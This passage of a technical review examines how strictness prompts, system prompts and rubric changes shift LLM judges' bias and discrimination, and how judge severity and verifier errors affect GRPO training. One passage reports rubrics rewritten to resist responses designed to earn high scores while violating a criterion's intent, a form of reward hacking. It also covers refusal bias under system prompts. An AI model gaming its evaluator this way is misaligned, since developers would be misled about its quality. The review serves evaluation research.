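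Compared with the critical prompt alone, probe-guided steering improved both rates for both judges in the table. Across all the tests, which included two more judges and a harder benchmark, both rates improved in 7 of 10 comparisons. In the other three, the judge located more errors but accepted 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points fewer sound solutions. These rates don't convert directly into d', because a judge gets credit for a flawed solution only if it identifies the exact step where the first error occurs.

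A probe can improve both rates because it adds information about which responses are flawed. For example, a judge with the same d' as judge A (1.28) and a threshold midway between the two curves rejects 74 of 100 flawed responses and 26 of 100 sound ones. Suppose a probe is right 70% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If the threshold becomes half a standard deviation stricter when the probe flags a flaw and half a standard deviation more lenient when it doesn't, the judge rejects about 78 flawed responses and 22 sound ones. If the probe is no better than a coin flip, the same adjustments produce about 71 and 29, which is worse on both counts.

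The probes reached that accuracy by training on several thousand solutions that an automatic pipeline had labeled correct or incorrect. They also drew on information that the judge's hidden states contained but its verdicts didn't fully reflect. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model can't use it. Zhou and colleagues chose some settings using part of the test benchmark, so the gains may look slightly larger than they would be on new problems.

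### System prompts and refusals

A similar pattern appears when chatbots decide whether to refuse a request. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The prompts covered eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail. An unsafe request counted as the signal and a refusal as the positive response, so a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

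More detailed prompts made the models more likely to refuse. Average c fell from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.44 for explicit ones and 0.36 for explicit ones with a default for uncertain cases. Average d' did not differ significantly across the three (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar pattern with longer prompts for exam marking.

The priority stated in the prompt affected both the models' readiness to refuse (c) and their discrimination (d'). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts about refusing, where average c was 0.30, than under prompts about answering, where it was 0.55. Average d' was 2.46 under prompts about answering, 2.25 under prompts about relying on evidence and 2.28 under prompts about asking for clarification.

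Gupta and Tanwisuth emphasize that the priority explained much more of the variation in c than in d' (a partial eta squared of 0.286 against 0.080). But that statistic depends on how noisy each measure is, and d' is noisier. The largest reported differences are similar in size, 0.25 for c and 0.21 for d'. Consistency across models is better evidence for their conclusion, because the effect on c had the same direction in every model and the effect on d' did not.

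Some of the difference in d' may also come from how the study counted refusals. A model that responded to a dangerous request with a clarifying question counted as not refusing, even if it had recognized the danger. Prompts about clarification raised the share of such questions from 32% to 47%.

### Base rates and cases where discrimination changed

In *Represented but misread*, telling models what share of the texts were AI-written moved the criterion more reliably than d'. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge that trusted the figure would shift its log-odds by 2.77 for every text. Base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40, and each shifted by almost the same amount for every text. After assistant training, five of the six models shifted by 3.7 to 10.9, and the shift varied widely between texts. So only the base models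 behaved as if a single threshold had moved, but developers normally use assistant-trained models as judges.

Assistant training also reduced discrimination, lowering d' by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. Cacioli found that on factual questions, instruction training mainly moved the criterion, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

Correctly labelled examples raised discrimination more often. When the prompt included 16 labelled texts, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries, while two examples made hardly any difference. The examples showed the models which features went with which label, which a stated base rate does not do. Dong and colleagues gave models the same kind of information by training them on correct answers, and this also raised sensitivity.

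Correct labels for one kind of text can also teach a model a rule that fails on another. In *Represented but misread*, training on about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles made a model better at recognizing AI-written newspaper and textbook passages. But the same training made it tend to rate human chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones.

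## Experiments that change the rubric

Telling a judge to be strict leaves its criteria unchanged, but a developer can also change the criteria, for example by replacing "gives safe advice" with "warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin". *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats the same model with a new rubric as a new measuring instrument. Harder criteria lower scores almost by definition, so a fall in the average score is very weak evidence that the new instrument is better at telling good responses from bad ones.

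### When a harder criterion helps

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has one item, the correct dose, and that 80% of the better responses and 40% of the weaker ones meet it. If a judge scores one of each, the better response gets the higher score 48% of the time, the weaker one does 8% of the time, and the rest are ties.

If the average score is 60%, adding an item that every response meets raises it to 80%, and adding one that no response meets lowers it to 30%. Neither item changes which response wins. The table shows three other items, each met by 30% of all responses. The figures assume that there are equal numbers of better and weaker responses and that, within each group, meeting one item is unrelated to meeting the other.

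| Rubric (share of better and weaker responses that meet the new item) | Average score | Better response wins | Tie | Weaker response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose only | 60% | 48% | 44% | 8% |
| Plus "names the drug interaction" (50% and 10%) | 45% | 65% | 28% | 7% |
| Plus "cites a guideline by number" (30% and 30%) | 45% | 47% | 37% | 16% |
| Plus "stays under 100 words" (20% and 40%) | 45% | 38% | 41% | 21% |

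Each of the three additions lowers the average by 15 points, but only the drug interaction item improves discrimination. The guideline item breaks some ties at random and cancels some correct results, and the word limit favours the weaker responses.

A very hard item also separates few responses. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and an item separates 16 of them if four responses meet it, 12 if two do, and 7 if only one does. Making an item harder is therefore most useful when nearly every response already meets it.

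Roy and colleagues note that some criteria, such as length, distinguish many responses without showing which is better. They removed such criteria by keeping only those on which the response people preferred usually scored higher. On new pairs of responses, this raised three judges' average accuracy in predicting people's choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. The judges apply the same rubric to both responses in a pair, so a general drop in scores could not have produced the gain.

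They also rewrote criteria to resist responses designed to earn a high score while violating the criterion's intent. The share of such attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges hardly changed. This is weaker evidence, because a rubric that was only harsher could produce both results. The success rate covers only bad responses, and judges can still agree about which of two responses is better when every score falls.

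### Medical answers with one flaw

In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026; not the group behind the restaurant experiment) tested rubrics on pairs of nearly identical answers. They took physician-reviewed answers from HealthBench and had GPT-4.1 make a copy of each with exactly one clinically important flaw, such as a missing warning sign, a change in how urgently the patient should seek care, or unjustified reassurance.

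GPT-4.1 also served as the judge. It scored each pair six times, three times in each order, and the majority decided the result. Across four conditions, it had no rubric, six generic criteria, a rubric that GPT-4o wrote for the question, or a rubric from the paper's own system. That system searches medical websites, breaks what it finds into separate facts, and turns them into criteria.

| Rubric | Original answer wins | Tie | Flawed copy wins | Average score difference |
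|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% | 0.83 |
| Generic | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% | 1.88 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% | 4.97 |
| Built from retrieved evidence | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% | 8.66 |

With each more specific rubric, the original answer won more often and the flawed copy less often, which is good evidence that the judge was discriminating better. The generic rubric already covered warning signs, urgency and false reassurance, but its items were so broad that an answer missing one warning could still meet them. A question-specific item can name the missing warning. Even with the best rubric, though, the judge could not separate about 62% of the pairs.

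The score differences are much less informative because the rubrics use different point scales. The generic rubric has 13 points, while the paper's example of a retrieval-built rubric runs from −21 to 69. If that example is typical, the retrieval-built rubrics' difference of 8.66 is about 10% of their scale, while the generic rubric's difference of 1.88 is about 14% of its scale.

Chen and colleagues also report areas under the ROC curve of 0.79 without a rubric, 0.92 with the generic one, and about 0.98 with each of the two question-specific rubrics. These areas are hard to reconcile with so many ties, because counting a tie as half a win would give 0.58, 0.63, 0.65 and 0.69. The published areas may use the average of the six score differences, which can be slightly positive even when the majority result is a tie. Both calculations put the rubrics in the same order, but the published areas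 for the two question-specific rubrics are almost equal, so the evidence for an advantage from retrieval comes mainly from the win rate.

The copy is labeled worse because GPT-4.1 edited it to add flaws, which makes the labels easy to produce and fairly clear. However, GPT-4.1 was also the judge looking for those flaws, and another judge might find them easier or harder to spot.

### Broad and specific criteria

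*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared four levels of rubric detail on HealthBench questions: no rubric, five broad criteria such as accuracy and completeness, 37 criteria shared by groups of questions, and the criteria physicians wrote for each question. Qwen judges of several sizes chose between a good and a bad response. They chose the good one most often with the physicians' criteria, and more often with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. The broad criteria produced many ties because judges often found that both responses met them.

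The test was probably easy, and its design favoured specific rubrics. Physicians wrote the good responses. For the bad ones, Dhole and Agichtein had a Qwen model answer each question while following rubrics for other, randomly chosen questions. Such a response may be fluent and complete in a general way but miss what the patient needed, so it can pass a broad criterion and fail a specific one. The result shows that specific criteria catch answers written to meet the wrong rubric, which is a much larger fault than the single flaws in the medical study.

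Dhole and Agichtein also had a language model write rubrics for 300 questions, and the scores show how severity and ranking can come apart when the rubric changes. These are the scores that one judge gave to the same physician-written responses:

| Source of the rubric | Average score | Rank correlation with scores under physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 0.37 | 1 |
| Model, no examples | −0.04 | 0.43 |
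| Model, random example rubrics | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Model, rubrics from similar questions | 0.41 | 0.55 |

The rubrics written without examples were far harsher than those written with random examples, but ranked the responses almost as well. Part of that harshness may come from items that mistakenly deduct points for good behaviour. In the paper's example, about a woman in labour at a rural clinic, five of the ten items do this. One deducts five points from a response that avoids suggesting that complications be managed at home. The scoring rule adds up the points of every item a response meets, so a perfect response would gain 17 points and lose 17. A developer who saw only an average score near zero could mistake this rubric for a demanding one.

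*RubricRAG* takes its name from its method of using examples from similar questions. These examples also helped judges prefer the good responses more often than random examples did. However, they introduced a different fault, overlapping items that count the same point twice. For example, one item rewards advice to transfer the patient and another penalizes its absence.

### Splitting criteria that many responses meet

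Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, built a method around the problem of criteria that are too easy. A language model reads the question and eight sample responses and proposes a first rubric. The method then repeats three steps:

1. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model breaks it into narrower ones.
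2. A filter removes criteria that favour the output of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over that of a stronger one, GPT-4o.
3. A second filter removes criteria that largely repeat others.

The process stops once the filters have rejected more than 15 proposals. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

The paper supports the method with a bound on the judge's error. It gives each criterion an "edge", μ, which is positive if the criterion tends to favour the better response. In the medicine example, the edge is the difference between the two pass rates: 0.4 for the drug interaction, 0 for the guideline number and −0.2 for the word limit. For m criteria with the same edge, equal weights, the same noise variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between their errors:

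probability of a wrong choice ≤ exp(−m × μ² / (2σ² × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)))

The average pass rate doesn't appear in the formula. Adding criteria lowers the bound if their edges are positive, but correlation between criteria limits the benefit. With ρ at 0.2, going from 7 criteria to 20 is like going from 3.2 independent criteria to 4.2. Shen and colleagues therefore also adjust the weights so that groups of correlated criteria don't dominate the score.

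Judge accuracy was measured on two sets of response pairs. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses to difficult questions, and one response in each pair is objectively correct. The other set has about 10,000 pairs from a public chatbot comparison site, along with people's choices between the two responses.

| Rubric | GPT-4o judge, JudgeBench | GPT-4o judge, human choices | Llama 405B judge, JudgeBench | Llama 405B judge, human choices |
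|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Split and filtered, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

These results measure discrimination directly, and the full method beat the judge without a rubric in all four columns. But rubrics written from the question alone lowered both judges' scores on JudgeBench to below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because ties counted as errors or some criteria favoured the wrong response.

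Splitting the criteria may not have caused most of the gain on JudgeBench. The sample responses came from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when Shen and colleagues used samples from GPT-4o alone, the full method's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. JudgeBench questions have right answers, so Gemini's samples may have added correct solutions to the rubric, which would help the judge discriminate by giving it something like an answer key. This explanation fits the results on human choices less well. Many chatbot requests have no single right answer, yet splitting and filtering improved the GPT-4o judge more on the human choices than on JudgeBench.

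The filter that favours the stronger model could remove the criteria on which a weaker model does better. Shen and colleagues warn that people sometimes prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommend switching the filter off for such tasks.

### Criteria for exceptional answers

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that compared grading scales, generated rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. They wanted criteria hard enough to challenge the best models. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, proposed criteria after reading a reference response, and another step merged their proposals. A model then studied two high-scoring responses and added criteria to distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. In the paper's example, "Is the code correct?" becomes a question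 about whether the code handles an edge case within a given time limit.

The paper calls the rubrics highly discriminative and notes that even Qwen3-235B, a large model, averages only about 0.6. The low average is evidence of severity. An item that no model could meet would lower it further without helping to distinguish between models. The score distributions of larger and smaller models also separate clearly, which is better evidence of discrimination if the larger models write better answers. But this comparison uses the finished rubrics, so it doesn't show how much the harder criteria contributed.

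The two responses count as excellent because they scored well on the earlier rubric, so the choice of responses is also somewhat circular. Nobody labels one as better than the other, so a feature that distinguishes them could be a matter of style.

Two other results are indirect. Models trained on rubrics that included the harder criteria scored higher on medical benchmarks (66.2 versus 65.0 on HealthBench and 79.5 versus 75.6 on LLMEval-Med). Li and colleagues also compared human and model verdicts on 940 criteria. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a judge with 7 billion parameters and between 0.74 and 0.80 for judges with 30 billion or more. This shows that larger judges apply the criteria much as people do, but not that meeting the criteria makes a response better.

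### Reversing the criterion

A new criterion can help only if the judge applies it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of 1,000 HealthBench criteria while keeping the conversation and the response the same. Mistral-7B wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reversed its verdict on only 16.8% of responses by a Gemma model and 32.2% of responses by a Llama model.

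Those rates suggest that the judge mostly ignored the criterion, but the detailed counts are more ambiguous:

| Verdicts on the original and reversed criterion | Gemma responses | Llama responses |
|---|---|---|
| Different | 168 | 322 |
| Violated both times | 824 | 646 |
| Satisfied both times | 8 | 31 |

Almost all the unchanged verdicts were rejections. Across both versions, the judge found the criterion satisfied only 9% of the time for Gemma and 19% for Llama. Because passes were so rare, at most 18.4% of verdicts could have reversed for Gemma and 38.4% for Llama.

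Some double rejections may also be correct. If the original criterion is "advises the patient to see a doctor" and the reversed one is "advises the patient not to see a doctor", a response that doesn't mention doctors meets neither, so a perfect judge would reject it both times.

Still, the counts show no sign that the judge responded to the reversal. If its verdicts on the two versions were unrelated, the same pass rates would make the verdict reverse in about 17.0% of Gemma cases and 32.7% of Llama cases, nearly the same as the observed figures. Some responses may be more likely to pass under any criterion, which could hide a weak effect.

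A companion experiment gives clearer evidence because it kept the criterion fixed and changed the response. For each criterion, Mistral wrote one response to satisfy it and one to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The counts imply that the judge passed 59% of the satisfying responses and 40% of the violating ones, for a d' of about 0.5 and a decision criterion c close to zero. So this judge used the rubric, but poorly, and wasn't severe on these responses. That makes it more likely that many of the double rejections in the first experiment came from responses that met neither version of the criterion.

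Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88 on four sets of responses. They see this as a possible sign of bias in rubric wording, but some criteria are harder to meet than others, so a classifier could partly predict even a perfect judge's verdicts by recognizing the hard ones.

Newer judges do better on a related test. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering of a scale, so that 1 rather than 5 meant excellent, and converted the scores back. On news summaries, GPT-5.4 gave the same score under both numberings 81.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% when it repeated the test with the original numbering. A judge that kept giving the same number regardless of its meaning would have agreed only on the middle score. Reversing the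 numbering still lowered agreement by more than 2 percentage points beyond the judge's ordinary inconsistency in 30 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini lost 24.9 points on the summaries.

AI judges can follow a rubric more literally than people do, so an absolute criterion can make them harsher. In one dataset that Rao and Callison-Burch examined, the rubric described the top level in absolute terms. Two of the three human raters still gave that level to two ChatGPT answers with small faults, while all five AI judges chose "Partially accurate" for the reason given in the rubric's text.

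A developer can't assume that a judge, especially a small model, will apply a new criterion. But the reversal results for one 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 don't justify assuming that current judges ignore their rubrics.

### Which changes improved discrimination

| Change | Task | Truth standard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing criteria that don't favour preferred responses | General chat | Human preferences | Moderate gain in accuracy |
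| Replacing generic criteria with question-specific ones | Medical answers with one flaw | Flaws inserted by GPT-4.1 | More correct choices and fewer wrong ones |
| Using physicians' criteria for each question | Medical answers | Physician-written answers against answers built for other questions | Higher accuracy on an easy test |
| Splitting and filtering broad criteria | Difficult questions and general chat | Correct answers and human preferences | Large gains, partly due to the sample responses |
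| Adding criteria for exceptional answers | Five domains | No labelled better and worse responses | Lower scores and indirect training gains |

The case for question-specific criteria is strongest in medicine, where two kinds of comparison support it. Gunjal and colleagues also found that judges chose approved medical answers over altered copies more often when they had the rubric for the question. For general chat, the evidence depends on human preferences, which may not match the criterion under test. Rao and Callison-Burch found that human ratings of "correctness" in one chat dataset correlated at 0.94 with ratings of overall helpfulness. If a new rubric made a judge check facts more carefully, the judge could agree less with those ratings even as it became better at finding errors.

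## What a harsher judge does to reinforcement learning

When a judge's grades serve as rewards, training algorithms often use the differences between the grades instead of the grades themselves. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

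The algorithm then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. It reinforces a response that scores 4 out of 10 if the rest of the group scored 3. A harsher judge therefore affects training only if it changes the score differences between responses to the same prompt.

### Graded scores

The table shows how different changes to a judge with a 0-to-10 scale affect a group of four responses.

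| Change to the judge | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, 6, 6, 4 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Two points off | 6, 4, 4, 2 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Six points off, with a floor at 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Eight points off, with a floor at 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Harsher on the middle responses only | 8, 5, 5, 4 | 1.67, −0.33, −0.33, −1.00 |
| More lenient on the middle responses only | 8, 7, 7, 4 | 1.00, 0.33, 0.33, −1.67 |

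Taking two points off every score also lowers the mean by two, so the advantages stay the same. The judge could take off up to four points without affecting training. At that point the worst response is at the bottom of the scale, so any further deduction lowers only the other scores and brings them closer to it. With six points off, the middle responses have the same score as the worst one, and the algorithm discourages all three equally. With eight points off, every response has the same score, so the algorithm learns nothing from this prompt.

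Some strict prompts are harsh enough that every response in a group can score zero. When Habibullah and colleagues told Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to be harsh, it gave 88% of students zero for a whole exam. If a judge gave zeros that often during training, and independently for each response, about 36% of groups of eight responses would score all zeros.

A lenient judge has the same problem at the top of the scale. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with an inexpensive OpenAI model as the judge. Late in training, the average reward was 98% of the maximum, which leaves little room for differences in reward between good and excellent responses. A harsher judge might have preserved more of those differences.

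The last two rows of the table show that the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. All four scores are in the same order as before, but the algorithm discourages the middle responses in one case and encourages them in the other. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training judges on their own assessments, correctly states that advantages don't change if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount. But it also states that training "relies strictly on within-prompt rollout rankings", which is true only if the gaps between the scores stay in proportion.

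### When constant severity stops cancelling out

Subtracting the group mean cancels any deduction that is the same for every score, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of scaling every score by the same factor. If a judge halves all its scores, from 8, 6, 6, 4 to 4, 3, 3, 2, the advantages stay the same.

Some versions of GRPO, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division. Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe Dr. GRPO in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty verifiers (the programs or models that check responses). Without the division, halving the scores changes the advantages from 2, 0, 0, −2 to 1, 0, 0, −1, so this prompt has half as much influence on the model.

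But the division also magnifies small differences, so scores of 8.1, 8, 8 and 7.9 produce the same advantages as 8, 6, 6 and 4. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the algorithm still treats those differences as large. A judge that squeezes its scores into a narrow range can therefore give its random errors more influence.

Constant severity also matters if different judges score responses in the same group. Suppose a harsher judge takes three points off the best response and one of the middle ones, so that 8, 6, 6, 4 becomes 5, 3, 6, 4. The two middle responses are equally good, but one now has the highest advantage in the group (1.34) and the other the lowest (−1.34). This could happen if a developer replaces a judge partway through a batch or divides the scoring between two models. Using different judges for different prompts is safer, since each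 group still has only one judge. Yang and colleagues follow the same principle when they drop random criteria from a rubric at each training step, dropping the same ones for every response in a group.

A judge that is harsher by a constant amount can also affect training through a fixed cut-off. If a developer rewards every response that scores at least 5, scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 produce three passes and one failure. If the judge deducts two points from each, only the best response passes, and the algorithm discourages the two middle responses it previously encouraged.

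*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off of this kind for questions about images. A response loses its whole reward if it scores below 0.5 on any criterion labeled essential. Before applying this rule, the method stretches the scores within each group to make small differences count, but a group that falls entirely below a set threshold can't rise above 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.90 become 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. Taking 0.3 off each original score leaves the stretched scores unchanged. Taking off 0.45 makes the stretched scores 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so three of the four responses lose their reward.

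A fixed penalty can have a similar effect. If three responses score 8, 6 and 4, and a fourth automatically gets 0 for breaking a formatting rule, the fourth has an advantage of −1.52, far below the −0.17 of the weakest valid response. If the judge takes four points off each valid response, the weakest also scores 0 and both have an advantage of −0.90, so training no longer favors a weak answer in the right format over one in the wrong format.

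Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used such a penalty in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a study of models learning to write Python. A response without a code block always received −0.25, even when the researchers deliberately corrupted the other rewards. When they reversed the test results for half of all groups, the results contained no information about correctness on average, but the model's best score still rose from 0.49 before training to 0.60. The model still learned from the penalty to produce a code block, which may account for much of the gain.

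A length penalty is subtracted from the judge's score, so its weight depends on how far apart the judge's scores are. A harsher judge that lowers every score by the same amount doesn't change how responses compare, but one that narrows the range of scores gives the penalty more weight. For example, a long response that scores 8 and loses 1.5 points for length beats a short one that scores 6 and has no penalty. If the judge halves its scores and the penalty stays the same, the long response ends up with 2.5 and loses to the short one, which has 3.

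### Pass/fail rewards

For a judge that only passes or fails responses, a change in severity can't cancel out in the same way, because the judge has to reverse some of its verdicts. Let truth be 1 for a sound response and 0 for a flawed one, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A flawed response passes at the wrong-acceptance rate, and J is how much more often a sound one passes, so:

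E[reward | truth] = wrong-acceptance rate + J × truth

The first term is the same for every response and disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. The expected result is:

J × (truth − share of sound responses in the group)

J therefore scales the whole learning signal. If J is 0.5, the average difference in reward between sound and flawed responses is half what a perfect judge would give. If J is 0, there is no difference, and if J is negative, training favours flawed responses. Gupta and Joshi note that this result is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the mean reward, but that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

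Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out that factor in *Rate or Fate?*. If q is the overall pass rate, the average gap between the advantages of sound and flawed responses in a very large group is:

gap = J / √(q × (1 − q))

Severity can change this gap even when d' stays the same, because it changes both J and q. In the earlier examples, Judge A passes 90% of sound responses and 50% of flawed ones, Judge B passes 67% and 20%, and the more severe version of B passes 29% and 3%. All three have almost the same d'. Judge C, which passes 80% and 7%, is more discriminating.

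Suppose the task is hard and only one response in ten is sound. Judge A's overall pass rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50% = 54%, so its gap is 0.40 / √(0.54 × 0.46) = 0.80. The table also gives the average gap in groups of eight, where a group contributes nothing if all its rewards are the same.

| Judge | J | Pass rate | Gap, very large groups | Groups of eight with identical rewards | Gap, groups of eight |
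|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 54% | 0.80 | 1% | 0.74 |
| B | 0.47 | 25% | 1.09 | 10% | 0.95 |
| B, more severe | 0.26 | 6% | 1.13 | 63% | 0.64 |
| C | 0.73 | 14% | 2.09 | 29% | 1.62 |

In very large groups, the more severe version of B has a slightly larger gap than B despite its much lower J, because the severe version passes so few responses that the algorithm gives each pass a lot of weight. If one response in a group of eight passes, its advantage is 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.38.

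But the more severe judge fails all eight responses in 63% of groups. When those groups count as zero, it has the smallest gap of the four judges. Even a perfect judge would fail every response in 43% of groups, because those groups contain no sound response. But when a group does contain one, the more severe judge still fails every response about half the time, compared with about 5% of the time for B.

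When a group contains no sound response, a lenient judge often still passes some responses and fails others, so the algorithm reinforces some flawed responses over others for no good reason. This happens in 99% of such groups with judge A, 83% with B and 22% with the more severe version. If the errors are random, they average out over many prompts, but they make each update noisier.

Some algorithms discard groups with identical rewards, and a developer can generate new groups to replace them. To fill a batch, the developer would need to generate about 2.7 times as many groups with the more severe version of B as with a judge that never gave a group identical rewards, and 1.1 times as many with B. The remaining groups have a larger average gap with the more severe judge (1.73 compared with 1.06), but not large enough to make up for the extra computation.

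The results change when half of the responses are sound:

| Judge | Pass rate | Gap, very large groups | Groups of eight with identical rewards | Gap, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.87 | 6% | 0.79 |
| B | 44% | 0.95 | 1% | 0.88 |
| B, more severe | 16% | 0.71 | 25% | 0.57 |
| C | 44% | 1.47 | 1% | 1.36 |

B's lead over A is now smaller. When nine in ten responses are sound, A and B have the same gap in groups of eight (0.89), and A is ahead in very large groups. So B's extra severity helps most at the start of training on a hard task, and less as the model improves. Judge C is the best in both tables by a wide margin.

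Without division by the standard deviation, the gap in a very large group equals J regardless of how many responses are sound. B would then be slightly better than A throughout training, and the more severe version would be clearly worse than both.

### Reward variance

If a judge passes a fraction q of responses, the variance of the pass/fail reward is q × (1 − q), which is highest when the judge passes half of them. Rad and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned most from prompts they solved about half the time. With a perfect judge, a prompt that the model almost always or almost never solves provides few useful comparisons.

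Severity can make a useful prompt look too difficult. If the model solves a prompt half the time, its pass rate under the more severe version of B is only 16%. A developer who keeps only prompts with pass rates between, say, 20% and 80% would discard that prompt.

High variance doesn't mean a judge is good, though. A judge that passes responses by coin flip has the highest possible variance, but its J is 0. A developer who sees more varied rewards after a prompt change still has to check whether the judge gives higher rewards to better responses.

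### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of J by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight programs for each problem. The researchers used test cases to check whether each program was correct, then randomly flipped some of the pass/fail rewards to produce different error rates. They trained the model five times in each setting, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

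| J | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was 0, and almost completely lost its ability when it was negative. In the paper's mathematical model, any positive J eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, and errors only slow training. The experiment can't confirm this because the noisier runs were still behind when training ended. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty, a common addition that keeps a model close to its starting point. With that penalty, the predicted final accuracy depends on J.

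The two settings with a J of 0.3 show that wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can affect training differently. The verifier that made only wrong rejections did better by 1.4 percentage points. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for how fast errors disappear late in training. But those formulas favour a verifier that makes no wrong rejections, the kind that did worse.

The gap between advantages explains the result better. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the verifier with only wrong rejections passes about 4% of programs and has a gap of 0.75 in groups of eight. The verifier with only wrong acceptances passes 74% and has a gap of 0.60. The two gaps are equal when the model solves half of its attempts, and above that rate wrong rejections are more harmful. On average, the models in this experiment never got close to that rate. These figures are only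 a rough guide, because real problems vary in difficulty.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that the more costly error can also depend on the model. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with four responses per question. These are the shares of new questions the models answered correctly afterwards:

| Verifier | J | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
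|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1 | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| 50% random wrong acceptances | 0.5 | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| 50% random wrong rejections | 0.5 | 84.1% | 80.0% |

Wrong acceptances were worse for the Qwen model, but wrong rejections were much worse for OLMo. Gupta and Joshi conclude from Rad and colleagues' result that wrong acceptances do more harm at equal J. The OLMo result is a clear exception, so a developer shouldn't assume that a harsher judge is safer.

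How errors are distributed within a group also matters. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with 16 responses each. The best validation scores averaged 0.891 when they reversed the results for whole groups with a probability of 10%, and 0.864 when they reversed individual results with the same probability, compared with 0.900 without errors. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were six runs with whole-group errors but only two with individual ones.

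A whole-group error reverses every advantage in the group. If 10% of groups are reversed, they cancel out another 10%, and the average signal keeps 80% of its strength. If the same error rate applies to individual responses instead, the errors mix up the comparisons within groups. For pass/fail rewards, J is 0.8 in both cases, so we can't tell from J alone which errors do more damage.

Plesner and colleagues also varied wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, but their method can't show which are worse. When only one kind of error affected a group, every response that produced code got the same reward, so the model learned nothing about correctness from that group. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially unchanged. Gupta and Joshi cite the paper as advice to avoid wrong acceptances first, but Plesner and colleagues write in the revised version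 that the experiment doesn't support a general preference between the two kinds of error.

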